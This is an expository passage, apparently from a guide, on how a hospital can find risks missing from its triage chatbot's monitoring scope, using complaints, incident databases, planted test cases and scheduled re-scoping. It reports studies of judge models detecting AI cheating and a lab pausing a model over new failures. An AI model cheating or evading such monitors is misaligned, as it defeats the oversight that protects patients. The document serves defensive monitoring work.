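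After finding a new risk, the hospital still needs a good detector for it. Zhong and colleagues added examples of the cheating they had found to the instructions of four judge models. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 36% to 44%, but the catch rate of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 86% to 58%. The examples may have made it focus too narrowly on those forms of cheating. The hospital should therefore test a new detector before relying on it.

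### Complaints and incident reports

Complaints can reveal a risk that has no detector. If 2% of the people affected by the 100 harmful interactions complained, the health service would receive two complaints a month, slightly more than the 1.6 hits expected from sampling. But people can complain only if they realise that something went wrong and know where to report it.

Participants in the NIST workshops expected that people would ignore automatic surveys, or that only unhappy users would answer them. They were also unsure where to report bad model behaviour rather than an ordinary security flaw. The hospital could avoid some of these problems by asking nurses and emergency doctors to report cases in which a patient arrived late after using the chatbot. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes finding misuse of Claude through a similar mix of detection tools, the company's own enforcement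 staff, outside partners and public information.

Incidents elsewhere can also reveal gaps. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that uses Claude to sort reports in the AI Incident Database into the MIT taxonomy's seven domains and 23 subdomains. If the hospital's scope uses the same taxonomy, a program can list the categories with incidents involving medical chatbots that aren't in the scope:

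categories to review = *I* − *S*

Here *I* is the set of categories with relevant incidents and *S* is the scope. A person should also read the incidents in categories that are in the scope. For example, the tool might file a case about a reassuring relative under false information, which the hospital already monitors. The subtraction would then show no gap, even though the false-information detector can't catch that problem.

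Mylius warns that the tool still misclassifies some incidents. In spot checks, its severity ratings differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The reports are also incomplete. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage and that companies have little incentive to report their own failures. A category with no reported incidents may therefore be safe, or its incidents may be hard for journalists to notice.

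### Planting test cases

The hospital can test for rare problems before they occur by writing artificial conversations that involve risks outside the scope and running them through a copy of the chatbot and its monitoring. One conversation might involve a patient with severe chest pain whose brother insists that it is only indigestion.

A nurse then reads the chatbot's answers. If the chatbot handles the cases badly, the risk belongs in the scope. If it handles them well, the hospital has some evidence for leaving the risk out, at least until the chatbot changes.

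Planted cases can also test the other methods for finding missing risks. Suppose the hospital plants 20 conversations in which the chatbot gives a kind of harmful advice that isn't on the list of risks, and the check for "other" problems flags 12. The estimated catch rate is 60%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. That estimate is still more informative than knowing that 1% of real findings fall under "other".

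Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio in a similar way on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This result shows that Clio sorts common topics well, but not that it would find a handful of dangerous conversations among a million.

Artificial cases are useful because many risks rarely appear in small samples of real conversations. When Elangovan and colleagues labelled 50 randomly chosen public conversations, they found no examples in five of their 14 categories, including fraud and disclosure of private information. Even after adding artificial conversations and some from their own testing, they had no example of copyright infringement.

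Someone has to think of a risk before planting a case, so this method can't discover a completely unexpected one. The hospital can get ideas from the categories the scoping agent rejected, from incidents elsewhere, and from staff who haven't seen the scope.

### When to set the scope again

Rao and colleagues do not specify what should trigger a new evaluation, or whether evaluations should follow a schedule or respond to events. A hospital can reasonably do both. Some changes are obvious reasons to repeat the scoping step.

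| Change | Example | What to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The chatbot can book appointments | Faulty tool calls and wrong bookings |
| New users | The hospital opens the chatbot to children or to Polish speakers | Risks specific to these patients, and detectors tested only on English-speaking adults |
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the chatbot | Every category excluded because the old model handled it well |
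| More independent work | The chatbot follows up with patients over several days | Actions that are harmless alone but harmful in sequence |
| New evidence | A sampled conversation, complaint or incident reveals a risk outside the scope | That risk and similar ones |

OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model that can work independently for long periods revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

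A hospital can look for some of these problems before it switches models. The Decoder describes an OpenAI method in which an unreleased model rewrites the next answer in real conversations. Researchers can then search the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how often a known problem will occur. The hospital could do the same with past triage conversations, if its privacy rules allow it. The replay produces only the next answer, so it can't show how patients would have responded to the new model.

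A program can detect a new tool or model in the chatbot's configuration and start the scoping step. A gradual change in how patients use the chatbot may not trigger that step, so the hospital also needs scheduled reviews, perhaps every six months.

At each review, people need to know why the scope looks as it does. A useful record contains:

- the versions of the taxonomy, use-case description and scoping model;
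- a decision on every category, with the reason and the evidence for it;
- the name of the person who approved the decision, and the date;
- the change that would reopen the decision.

For faulty tool calls, the entry might read: "Excluded on 3 March. The configuration gives the chatbot no access to other software. Reopen if anyone adds a tool." When the hospital adds appointment booking, a program can find this entry and send it back for review. If the agent excluded a category for lack of evidence, the entry should include that reason.

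An investigator can use the taxonomy version to distinguish risks that someone rejected from risks that nobody considered. If a patient comes to harm after a relative plays down the symptoms, the investigator can look for that risk in the taxonomy the hospital used. If it isn't there, the hospital has to add a category and find or build a detector for it, because correcting the scoping agent's reasoning won't be enough.
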